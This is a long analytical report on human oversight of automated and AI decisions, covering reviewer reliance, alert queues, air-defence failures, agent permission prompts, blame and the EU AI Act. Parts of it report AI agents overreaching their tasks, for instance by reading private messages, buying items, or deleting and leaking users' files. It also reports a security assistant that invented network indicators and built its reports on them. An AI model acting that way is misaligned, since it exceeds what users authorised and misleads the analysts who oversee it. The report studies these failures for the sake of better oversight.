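Reviewers could also get feedback on how they use the AI. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) study feedback on trust calibration together with transparency about the automation in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*. In a hospital, a monthly report might tell a radiologist that she had accepted 8 of the AI's 16 wrong readings and rejected 40 of its 784 right ones. She needs both figures, because a report that listed only the errors she missed would lead her to reject more advice, whether right or wrong.

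Such a report takes a long time to become informative. If the radiologist reads 200 scans a week and the AI is wrong about 2% of them, 16 errors take a month to accumulate. If she catches half of those, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Planted cases can supply more errors, but without them her report may describe how she handled the AI before it changed.

Showing people a performance record may not improve their judgement either. One aid that Chen and colleagues tested was a chart of the AI's and the participant's results over time. Participants engaged more with the task, but the gain in accuracy could have been due to chance (p = 0.092). In the earlier experiments on feedback, a good record made an adviser's first errors more persuasive.

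### The reviewer's job

Better displays help little if reviewers have no time to look at them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

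Participants wanted a clear role, insight into the AI, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve design considerations. The workshops show what reviewers find difficult, but the researchers didn't test whether jobs designed this way lead to fewer errors. After a change, reviewers who focus on the AI's known mistakes may also miss new ones elsewhere.

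Their framework draws on an account by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to see when she should, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. Interface design mostly helps her see when to intervene. A tired analyst with a large backlog may not be in a fit state to act, however good the display is.

Reviewers need enough authority to act on their judgement. An analyst who can refuse one payment but can't pause the model has to handle the errors from a broken data feed one alert at a time. Somebody on every shift should be able to switch to the fallback without waiting for a meeting. That person also needs protection from blame for a reasonable false alarm, or they won't use the authority in practice.

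Most of these remedies take time. A 30-second wait on each of 300 alerts adds up to two and a half hours a day. If answering first made each review at the invented fraud desk take 20% longer, analysts could read only 250 alerts instead of 300, and the 50 lost reviews in band C would cost about 627 a day. To make up for this, the remedy would have to raise the analysts' catch rate from 90% to about 93% without causing more wrong blocks. A bank can test whether the remedy achieves this, and can save time by using it only where a second look is likely to help.

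Pay can change how carefully people work. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), participants who started with a potential bonus and lost part of it for every wrong answer relied on the AI more appropriately. A bank would struggle to copy the scheme, because it usually learns about missed frauds but not about all the honest payments it blocks. Analysts who lost money only for the errors the bank discovered would have a reason to block too many payments.

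Most of these findings come from short experiments. Raees, Khan and colleagues argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that research on AI advice has largely neglected realistic decision settings. The last column of the table shows a gap that matters even more for changing risks.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost in time | Tested while the AI's reliability changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and separate verdicts | Mishra and colleagues found more correct decisions, mainly through more agreement | Reading time on every case | No |
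| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues found better resistance to wrong advice but no overall gain | A second decision or a wait of 30 seconds | Yes: Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit from answering first |
| Advice on request | Nair and colleagues found that advice misled people less often | A click, and less to read | No known test |
| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues found a gain of 7.6 points over sound and flawed advice together | A few seconds, plus running three more models | No |
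| Stated confidence | Chen and colleagues found higher accuracy in a group of 18 | A few seconds | No |
| Interface that adapts to trust | Srinivasan and Thomason found up to 38% less inappropriate reliance | A trust rating on every case, plus reading or a pause | No |
| Feedback on one's own reliance | Mostly indirect, from experiments that revealed the right answers | Minutes a month, plus the work of finding outcomes | Only for feedback on right answers, where trust did not keep up |
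| Job design | Faas and colleagues offer workshop findings, and *Raising the Stakes* supports one form of pay | Fewer cases per reviewer | No known test |

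## What happens when the threat moves faster than people can review?

Most ways of helping reviewers keep their own judgement take extra time, and a fast threat may leave none. A person's approval prevents harm only if:

waiting time + reading time < time until harm

Reviewers have only the time between the alert and the harm, so a late alert leaves them less. On Pix, a held payment goes through after 30 minutes during the day, so an analyst who needs ten minutes to check it has to start within 20. The wait for an analyst depends on how many other cases are in the queue, and it can grow much faster than the number of cases.

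### Why a few more alerts cause long delays

Suppose one analyst handles security alerts in the order they arrive. She takes ten minutes on average to read each one, so she can read six an hour. Alerts arrive at random, and reading times vary a lot. Let *s* be her spare capacity, which is six minus the average number of alerts per hour. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average time from alert to decision is 1/*s* hours, and she decides a share 1 − e^(−*st*) of the alerts within *t* hours.

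| Alerts per hour | Average time to a decision | Decided within 60 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 95% | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 86% | 63% | 15% |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 63% | 39% | 8% |
| 5.5 | 120 minutes | 39% | 22% | 4% |

Going from four alerts an hour to five adds a quarter to the analyst's work but doubles the delay, because it halves her spare capacity. If an attacker needs 30 minutes to do damage, she now stops only 39% of attacks in time. Her manager might still think she can cope, because she is free for ten minutes in every hour. Above six alerts an hour, the queue keeps growing until somebody starts dropping alerts.

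The average delay is also a poor guide to safety. At four alerts an hour, the average is 30 minutes, but more than a third of decisions take longer. Hiring more analysts reduces how long alerts wait, but not how long they take to read. Even if an analyst picked up every alert immediately, she would finish only 39% of them within five minutes.

### Alerts in a security operations centre

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its tools raise an alert when activity matches a warning sign, and software turns the alert into a ticket. An analyst looks up the addresses and files involved, searches the network records, and decides whether to close the ticket or investigate further. She also needs information that the tools usually lack, such as which computers the business can't do without.

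*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of security alerts at a few dozen a day in smaller companies and tens of thousands in large organisations. Most are false alarms. If each alert took ten minutes to review, 20,000 a day would keep more than 400 analysts busy for a full shift, so people can't review them all.

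AI assistants are meant to reduce how much analysts have to read. Albanese and colleagues tested one in a university's security centre, where members of their team had worked as junior analysts. They used an open-weight language model, which they could run locally to keep sensitive data on site. The assistant read a ticket, checked suspicious items against an outside threat database, searched the centre's records, and wrote a report with a suggested severity and next steps.

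The researchers ran the assistant on ten real tickets and also investigated each one by hand. The assistant found relevant background for eight. For the other two, it produced irrelevant or invented indicators, the technical traces analysts use to recognise an attack. It sometimes made up a network address or domain name, looked it up, and built the report on the result. The researchers could see this because the software logged every lookup.

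Two failures in ten tickets are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%. The assistant worked in seconds, but the researchers didn't time analysts with and without it, so we can't tell from the study how much time it would save. The study does show that an analyst needs to compare the addresses in the report with those in the ticket, because looking up an invented address could make a real attack appear harmless.

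In the analyst example, suppose an assistant cuts her reading time from 10 minutes to 7 when its report is right, but she needs 12 when it is wrong because she has to find the error and start again. If one report in five is wrong, her average is 8 minutes. At five alerts an hour, the average time to a decision, including the wait in the queue, falls from 60 minutes to about 25. The saving disappears if each wrong report takes her 22 minutes instead of 12.

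If she stops checking and spends seven minutes on every ticket, the average falls further, to about 17 minutes. The centre's speed figures would then look best when nobody was catching the assistant's mistakes.

### Slow attacks and fast-improving attackers

Some attacks leave plenty of time for review. In Albanese and colleagues' timeline of the intrusion at the US Democratic National Committee, Russian intelligence gained access in July 2015. The FBI contacted an IT contractor that September, but the contractor didn't discover unusual activity until late April 2016, the month the intruders stole thousands of documents. An analyst would have had months to review any alert. The difficulty was recognising the attack at all, so faster approval wouldn't have helped.

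The speed of a single attack is separate from the speed at which attackers' abilities grow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures that growth by giving AI models hacking tasks and estimating how long human experts would need for them. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the growth in task length over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends.

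AISI also ran models against simulated company networks. A version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it beat a second network that no model had beaten before. But the networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. On the shorter tasks, the newest models succeeded so often that the test could no longer measure their limits well.

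These results matter more for how often a centre revises its rules and instructions than for how quickly it responds to an attack. If the 4.7-month doubling trend continued, tools could handle tasks about six times as long by the time a centre made its next yearly revision. The results don't show how many minutes a real attack takes, because a model that can do a day's worth of expert work might still do it slowly.

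### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

With advance authorisation, people decide beforehand which steps software may take on its own, and under what conditions. The software takes reversible steps at once, such as cutting a suspicious computer off from the network, while a person decides on irreversible ones, such as wiping the computer's disk. An analyst still reviews the alert, but the attack can't spread while the alert waits in the queue.

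Suppose five alerts arrive an hour, an attack causes harm after 30 minutes, two in every 100 alerts are real attacks, and a successful attack costs 20,000. If the software waits for approval, the analyst is too late for 61% of attacks, which costs about 24,300 per 100 alerts. If it isolates every computer first, the 98 false alarms each leave an employee without a computer for an hour on average, which costs 5,880 at 60 per hour. Isolating first is cheaper as long as more than about one alert in 200 is real.

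The calculation assumes that isolation always works and that the analyst always judges correctly. It also gives every computer the same value. An office laptop can go offline for an hour without much harm, but one that runs hospital ward equipment can't. Reconnecting that computer doesn't undo what happened to a patient while it was offline, so whether a step is reversible depends on its consequences.

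*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked people's files. In the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss. The true share of permanent losses could be lower, because people may be more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute.

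Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes more of an agent's actions reversible. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system and interrupted the user less. The system gives users time to review changes properly, but it can't undo the disclosure of a leaked password.

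People have to set limits on automatic action, because software applies a faulty rule as quickly as a good one. If a broken data feed marks every computer as infected, software without a cap could shut down the whole organisation in minutes. A cap of, say, ten isolated computers an hour would prevent this and force a person to investigate. The centre also needs enough staff to release computers promptly. At 5.5 alerts an hour, wrong isolations would last two hours on average and cost twice as much.

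### The Patriot losses of 2003

An air-defence crew often has no reversible way to stop an incoming missile. The US Army's Patriot system, built for this situation, classifies objects on radar and can fire at them while a crew supervises. The 2003 system was automated but didn't use AI in the current sense.

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, according to Hawley's 2007 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The system had mistaken a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar and a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and three crew members died.

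The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a substantial success. None of the attacking missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. But the coalition made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or one in about 20,500 flights, a rate that could look negligible in a test. Because there were so few real targets, those two aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements.

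The Board identified several shortfalls. The system that lets aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot units couldn't reliably share what they saw with other air-defence systems, so a battery could be nearly alone. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. That design made sense for heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

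Hawley traces the operators' trust in Patriot to two decades of decisions. Earlier tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but developers didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training, which consisted largely of drills, didn't cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of firing early and trusting the system. The operator's job had gradually changed from controlling the system to supervising it, but the Army hadn't redesigned training or staffing for the new role.

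More time to decide would therefore have been a weak protection on its own, because an operator who didn't know that the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile had little reason to use the extra time. Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended more human control, along with changes to training. Hawley quotes the Board's recommendation that crews practise on confusing scenarios containing surprises.

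More human control can also slow the response to a real threat. The Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, when crews would need to react quickly to missiles and carefully to aircraft. The protocol could depend on the situation, with more automatic firing during a missile barrage and more human approval when most objects in the sky are friendly. The commander would then have to recognise the change in time, and a crew trained for only one way of working might struggle to switch.

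### Do military reviewers rely on AI differently?

Most experiments on automation bias use civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with people at the United States Military Academy, which trains army officers. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study describes this as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, and suggests that training in decision-making and AI can reduce the bias.

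The result is encouraging, but the two groups probably differ in much more than their training, including age and education. An experiment also can't reproduce the pressure on a crew that thinks a missile is coming. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that harm can come from decisions higher up in the military as well as from individual operators, and the Patriot reviews support this.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) uses an experiment in nine countries to examine how people's experience with AI relates to their reliance on it. Experience with AI in general is different from knowing how one weapon system fails. Patriot's operators had plenty of practice with their system, and through much of that practice they had learned to trust it.

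### The dispute over human control of targeting

In early 2026, a dispute broke out between the AI company Anthropic and the US government, partly over the distinction between fully autonomous weapons and weapons under human control, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times. The column argues that this distinction is less clear than it seems. Even when a person makes the final decision, an AI system can greatly increase the number of proposed targets and reduce the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds.

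Suppose one officer spends eight hours a day reviewing proposed targets for approval. With 100 proposals, she has just under five minutes for each, and with 1,000 she has about 29 seconds. She formally makes the decision in both cases, but in 29 seconds she may have time to read the recommendation and hardly any to check it against other evidence.

There is a good argument for letting machines act without approval in some situations. If a person must approve every shot during a heavy missile attack, defenders could die waiting for approval. A military that insists on slow approval may also lose to an opponent that doesn't. And as the Patriot losses show, a supervisor who trusts the software completely adds little protection.

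Defenders of human control argue that a wrong attack can't be undone, that people can bring context and judgement the system lacks, and that somebody must be answerable for the decision. A person with no time to exercise judgement can't provide much of this, so these defenders have reason to demand limits on the number and speed of proposals as well as a person's signature.

The urgency of a decision depends on what happens if nobody acts. A defender can't change when an incoming missile will arrive. When an army selects targets for its own attack, it often sets the pace itself, and waiting another hour may only mean missing an opportunity. Sometimes that opportunity matters a great deal, for example if the target is about to fire on troops. But a commander who wants to attack without proper review should be able to explain what would be lost by waiting, since targets aren't all urgent just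 because a system can propose them quickly.

### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent that asks before acting should give people enough time to review, because it waits for their answer. But people often approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) with 113 people who had no professional software background.

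Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

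| | Prompt for every action | Model reviews first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when shown in a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who saw a prompt for every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was less certain after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

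The rules protected so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking any necessary ones, but only ten of 35 participants chose it. Before the day began, participants had also said that the agent should never take certain actions. When "ask" rules later brought up 56 overreaching actions of this kind, participants approved 24.

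The 40% approval rate in the group prompted for every action may overstate the problem. It includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many people would welcome. Without that call, the rate is about 32%. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, so approving travel insurance counted as a failure even if the participant would have wanted it. The money and messages were also imaginary. However, participants took only about eight seconds per action, and people with real work to finish may not take longer.

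The experiment can't fully explain why people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so stricter participants had already blocked some actions and never saw prompts for them. That can't account for the whole difference, because more overreach went ahead in total. Having written rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

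Advance authorisation for agents therefore works only if the rules decide cases without sending them back to the user. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and proposing narrower rules based on their past choices, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. For reversible actions, the agent could announce its next action and give the user a short time to cancel it, with the option to undo it later. The experiment did not test these designs. With a countdown, the action would also go ahead unless the user cancelled it, so an inattentive user would let it through.

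### How people handle permission requests at work

Professional users often read permission requests selectively. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

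These habits are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people had become less careful than reported it. They also cite a report that users of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless and useful.

Practitioners seem to focus their attention on actions with worse consequences. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain more access rights, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Some relied on backups or an isolated environment and were less attentive when the agent worked inside it. This is sensible if the backups work and the agent can't reach anything outside the environment.

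The habit is less useful when a request looks ordinary but has unusual effects. In the survey, 63% had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. A reviewer can't judge a request well if it describes the command but not what will change, so Zhong and colleagues have users review the actual changes to their files.

### What differs between the three fields

| | Security operations centre | Air defence | AI agent asking permission |
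|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | From minutes to months | Very short for an incoming missile | No deadline while the agent waits |
| Can people undo the action? | Usually, if it only isolates a computer | No, once a missile hits | Often for files with backups, seldom for leaks |
| Feedback | Incomplete, since nobody may discover a wrongly closed alert | Few engagements to learn from, and grave errors | Often quick for deleted files, sometimes absent for leaks |
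| An opponent who learns | Yes | Yes | Usually none, because the agent exceeds its task by mistake |

Advance authorisation suits the security centre best, because the software can take reversible steps that give people time to review the threat. The centre's weak point is feedback, so, like a fraud desk, it needs to check a random sample of the cases the software treats as harmless, although each check takes time from urgent cases.

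Air defence crews can't learn much from their own engagements. In a month of war, Patriot crews faced nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. Exercises therefore have to supply most of the experience, and the problems they reveal have to be fixed. Exercises had already shown the problem with identifying friendly aircraft before it contributed to deaths.

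A user with an AI agent has more time and usually faces no enemy, so asking more often is an especially poor response to missed errors. Holding changes back until the user accepts them does little harm when nothing is urgent. For messages and payments, which are hard to undo, a firm rule such as a spending limit protects even a user who approves everything. The user has to choose that limit before the agent starts, when they aren't yet tempted to click "allow" to get a half-finished task done.

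## Who is responsible when a joint decision goes wrong?

A person who approves an AI's recommendation has formally made the decision, but that doesn't settle whether she is responsible for the result. "Responsible" can mean that someone has a duty to act before harm happens, that someone deserves blame afterwards, or that someone has to pay for the damage. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners, and an AI that used to find bleeding on head scans starts to miss it. The hospital had a duty to test the AI on the new scanners. A manager who heard about the missed bleeds and kept quiet deserves blame. The patient's compensation may come from an insurer that did nothing wrong.

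Victims can be compensated without deciding who was to blame. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into authorising a payment, up to a limit. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, even if neither made a mistake.

### Knowledge, time and authority

The usual defence of a reviewer who let an error through runs as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could reasonably have prevented it.
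2. A reviewer can prevent harm from wrong advice only if she has information that reveals the error, time to examine it, and authority to reject the advice.
3. This reviewer lacked at least one of these.
4. Therefore she doesn't deserve blame for this harm.

Premise 1 needs an exception for people who caused their own inability. A drunk driver can't brake in time, but he chose to drink. Likewise, a reviewer who skipped her training can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know how the AI fails. Premise 2 also covers information she should have looked up but didn't.

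Most real disputes are about premise 3. The officer in the earlier example had 29 seconds for each proposed target. She had the authority to refuse a target but hardly any time to find a reason to. Her superiors could answer that she accepted the job and could have complained. Those facts may give her a duty to report the workload, but the commander who set it had more power to change it.

In a negligence case, courts usually compare the person with a reasonably careful professional, regardless of that person's own ability. This stops people from using their own incompetence as an excuse. But the comparison becomes unfair if the court imagines a professional with plenty of time when the real one had 40 patients waiting.

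The argument shows only that the reviewer is not to blame. Others may still be to blame, and she may still be responsible in other ways. A single radiologist can hardly tell when the AI's error rate rises, but a department that pools its radiologists' disagreements can. The department then has the knowledge that the argument requires for blame, even though none of its radiologists does.

| | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Could deserve blame for |
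|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The case in front of her, but seldom the AI's recent error rate | Seconds or minutes | Usually this one decision | Approving a case she could have judged, or ignoring a warning sign |
| Manager | Workloads, override counts, complaints | Days or weeks | Staffing, instructions, sometimes a pause | Setting a pace at which nobody can review properly |
| Deploying organisation | Outcomes, if it collects them | Months | Buying, testing and suspending the AI | Counting reviewers as a safeguard without checking that they are one |
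| Developer | Training data, test results, reports from other customers | Months | Redesigning, updating or withdrawing the AI | Hiding known weaknesses, or ignoring reports of new ones |

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody deserves blame for some of the harm caused by machines that keep learning in use. We hold people responsible for what a machine does because they control it, and they can control it only if they can predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

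One objection is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the exact event. Someone who owns a dog he knows bites is responsible even if he can't predict whom it will bite. Similarly, a bank can't describe next year's scam, but it knows there will be one, so it deserves blame if it has no way of noticing. Many fraud and medical models also stay fixed between updates while the world around them changes, and a bank using such a model could reduce its ignorance through better monitoring.

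A smaller gap in responsibility remains. If a hospital monitors its AI well, and a new disease still causes three missed diagnoses before the weekly check, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may be to blame for a death in a storm that forecasters couldn't have predicted. The patients can still receive compensation, and the hospital still has a duty to act before another diagnosis is missed.

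In practice, the larger problem may be that several parties share responsibility and each can blame the others. The developer can say that the hospital used the AI on the wrong patients, the hospital can say that a doctor approved every result, and the doctor can say that she had no time to check them. Matthias's argument doesn't apply here, because all three could have acted differently.

### Meaningful human control

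*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for keeping people responsible for an automated system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise their responsibility for its effects.

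Both conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules, and they don't require a person to approve each action. Brazil's cap on night-time transfers can meet them even though nobody judges the individual transfers. An arrangement in which an analyst approves payments without reading them may meet neither condition.

A changing risk can end meaningful control even when the software and the analysts work exactly as before. The invented fraud desk releases low-scoring payments because few of them are frauds. Once the gang learns to get low scores, the desk's decisions no longer respond to whether someone is stealing the money, so the arrangement no longer meets the tracking condition.

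Tracing can also fail when knowledge is divided. An engineer at the supplier may understand the model but not the bank's customers, whom only the analyst knows. Here the condition may be too strict, since the two could understand enough between them if they talked. It may also be too easy to satisfy on paper if the bank just names an executive and sends her on a training course.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. A bank wants to reduce its losses, and a customer wants her rent to arrive on time. A rule that tracks the bank's reasons perfectly could still treat the customer badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also provide no measure of how closely a system must track reasons, so an inspector would need a more concrete test, such as counting how many seeded errors the reviewers catch.

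### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had only limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

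Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light misled the operators about whether a valve had closed. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. In both cases, early accounts put much of the blame on the people at the controls.

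The term "crumple zone" is easy to overuse. An operator may deserve the blame she receives, so we have to check what she knew and could have done before applying the term to her. She may also suffer less than the term suggests when her employer pays the damages.

### The crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, published its report in November 2019.

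The software had detected Herzberg several seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the driver to intervene.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

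| | What they could have done beforehand | What they answered for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watched the road and braked | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Kept the second crew member, checked the recordings, designed for pedestrians anywhere on the road | Settled with family members and lost permission to test in Arizona; prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges |
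| State of Arizona | Required a safety plan before allowing tests | Criticism in the NTSB's report |

Elish's description fits the criminal case well, since only the person nearest the crash was convicted. But the driver was also at fault, because she had the authority to brake and would have had more time and information if she had been watching the road. Her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide. Uber's managers could have predicted that people who watch a mostly reliable machine for hours would stop paying attention, and they had recordings that could have confirmed it.

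Convicting one driver also does little to protect other pedestrians, because the company decided whether the car carried a second crew member, how its emergency braking worked and what its software assumed about pedestrians.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Doctors have to think about how others will judge them for overriding an AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The scenarios varied in whether an AI had recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor had followed that advice.

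Participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted a recommendation for standard care than if she had rejected it. If the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not protect her in the same way. A doctor is therefore safest from blame when the AI and ordinary practice agree and she follows both. That is awkward when the risk changes, because the AI and ordinary practice may both be out of date, and a doctor who notices this first cannot cite either in her defence.

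In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge invented lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had spotted the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect.

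These were short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and many malpractice claims settle before trial. The patient also came to harm in every version, which may have made the doctor's choice look worse in hindsight. But even a mistaken belief about what jurors would do can affect how doctors behave.

The incentive to follow the AI can be strong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify her decision in the records, and she risks a claim for delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

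Suppose this happens 100 times and the doctor is right in 90 of the cases. Always overriding the AI would delay ten diagnoses, while always following it would lead to 90 needless biopsies. If a delay does five times as much harm as a needless biopsy, overriding is better for patients, at 50 units of harm against 90. But if a fifth of the delays lead to a claim and none of the biopsies do, the doctor faces two claims for overriding and none for following. Better judgement won't remove her incentive to follow the AI, so a hospital that wants her to use her judgement has to support reasonable overrides, including some that turn out badly.

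### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides the duty to take precautions between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

*Article 14* (European Commission) requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though awareness and training often don't stop people from following bad advice. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people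 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

*Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This comes close to the conditions in the argument about blame, but time is included only by implication, as part of "support". A bank could argue that it had trained and authorised its staff, even if they had eight seconds for each case.

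Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation can document the training, the job description and the stop button without knowing whether overseers would press it at the right moment.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit and benefits. For AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated this law from a larger package so the new dates would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026.

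Whether the duties apply can depend on small differences in a system's purpose. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, a system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud isn't high-risk, so a typical bank fraud desk falls outside both articles. But the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* count a system as high-risk if it flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even though a case handler then investigates each flagged claim. A flag can delay or suspend the payment, so the system influences access to the benefit before the case handler decides.

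Other systems are exempt from the duties because a person is supposed to check their output. One example is an AI that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission treats this as a narrow task because the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. If case handlers stop opening the reports because the summaries are usually good, the reason for the exemption no longer holds, but outsiders see no change in the system.

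### When a score counts as the decision

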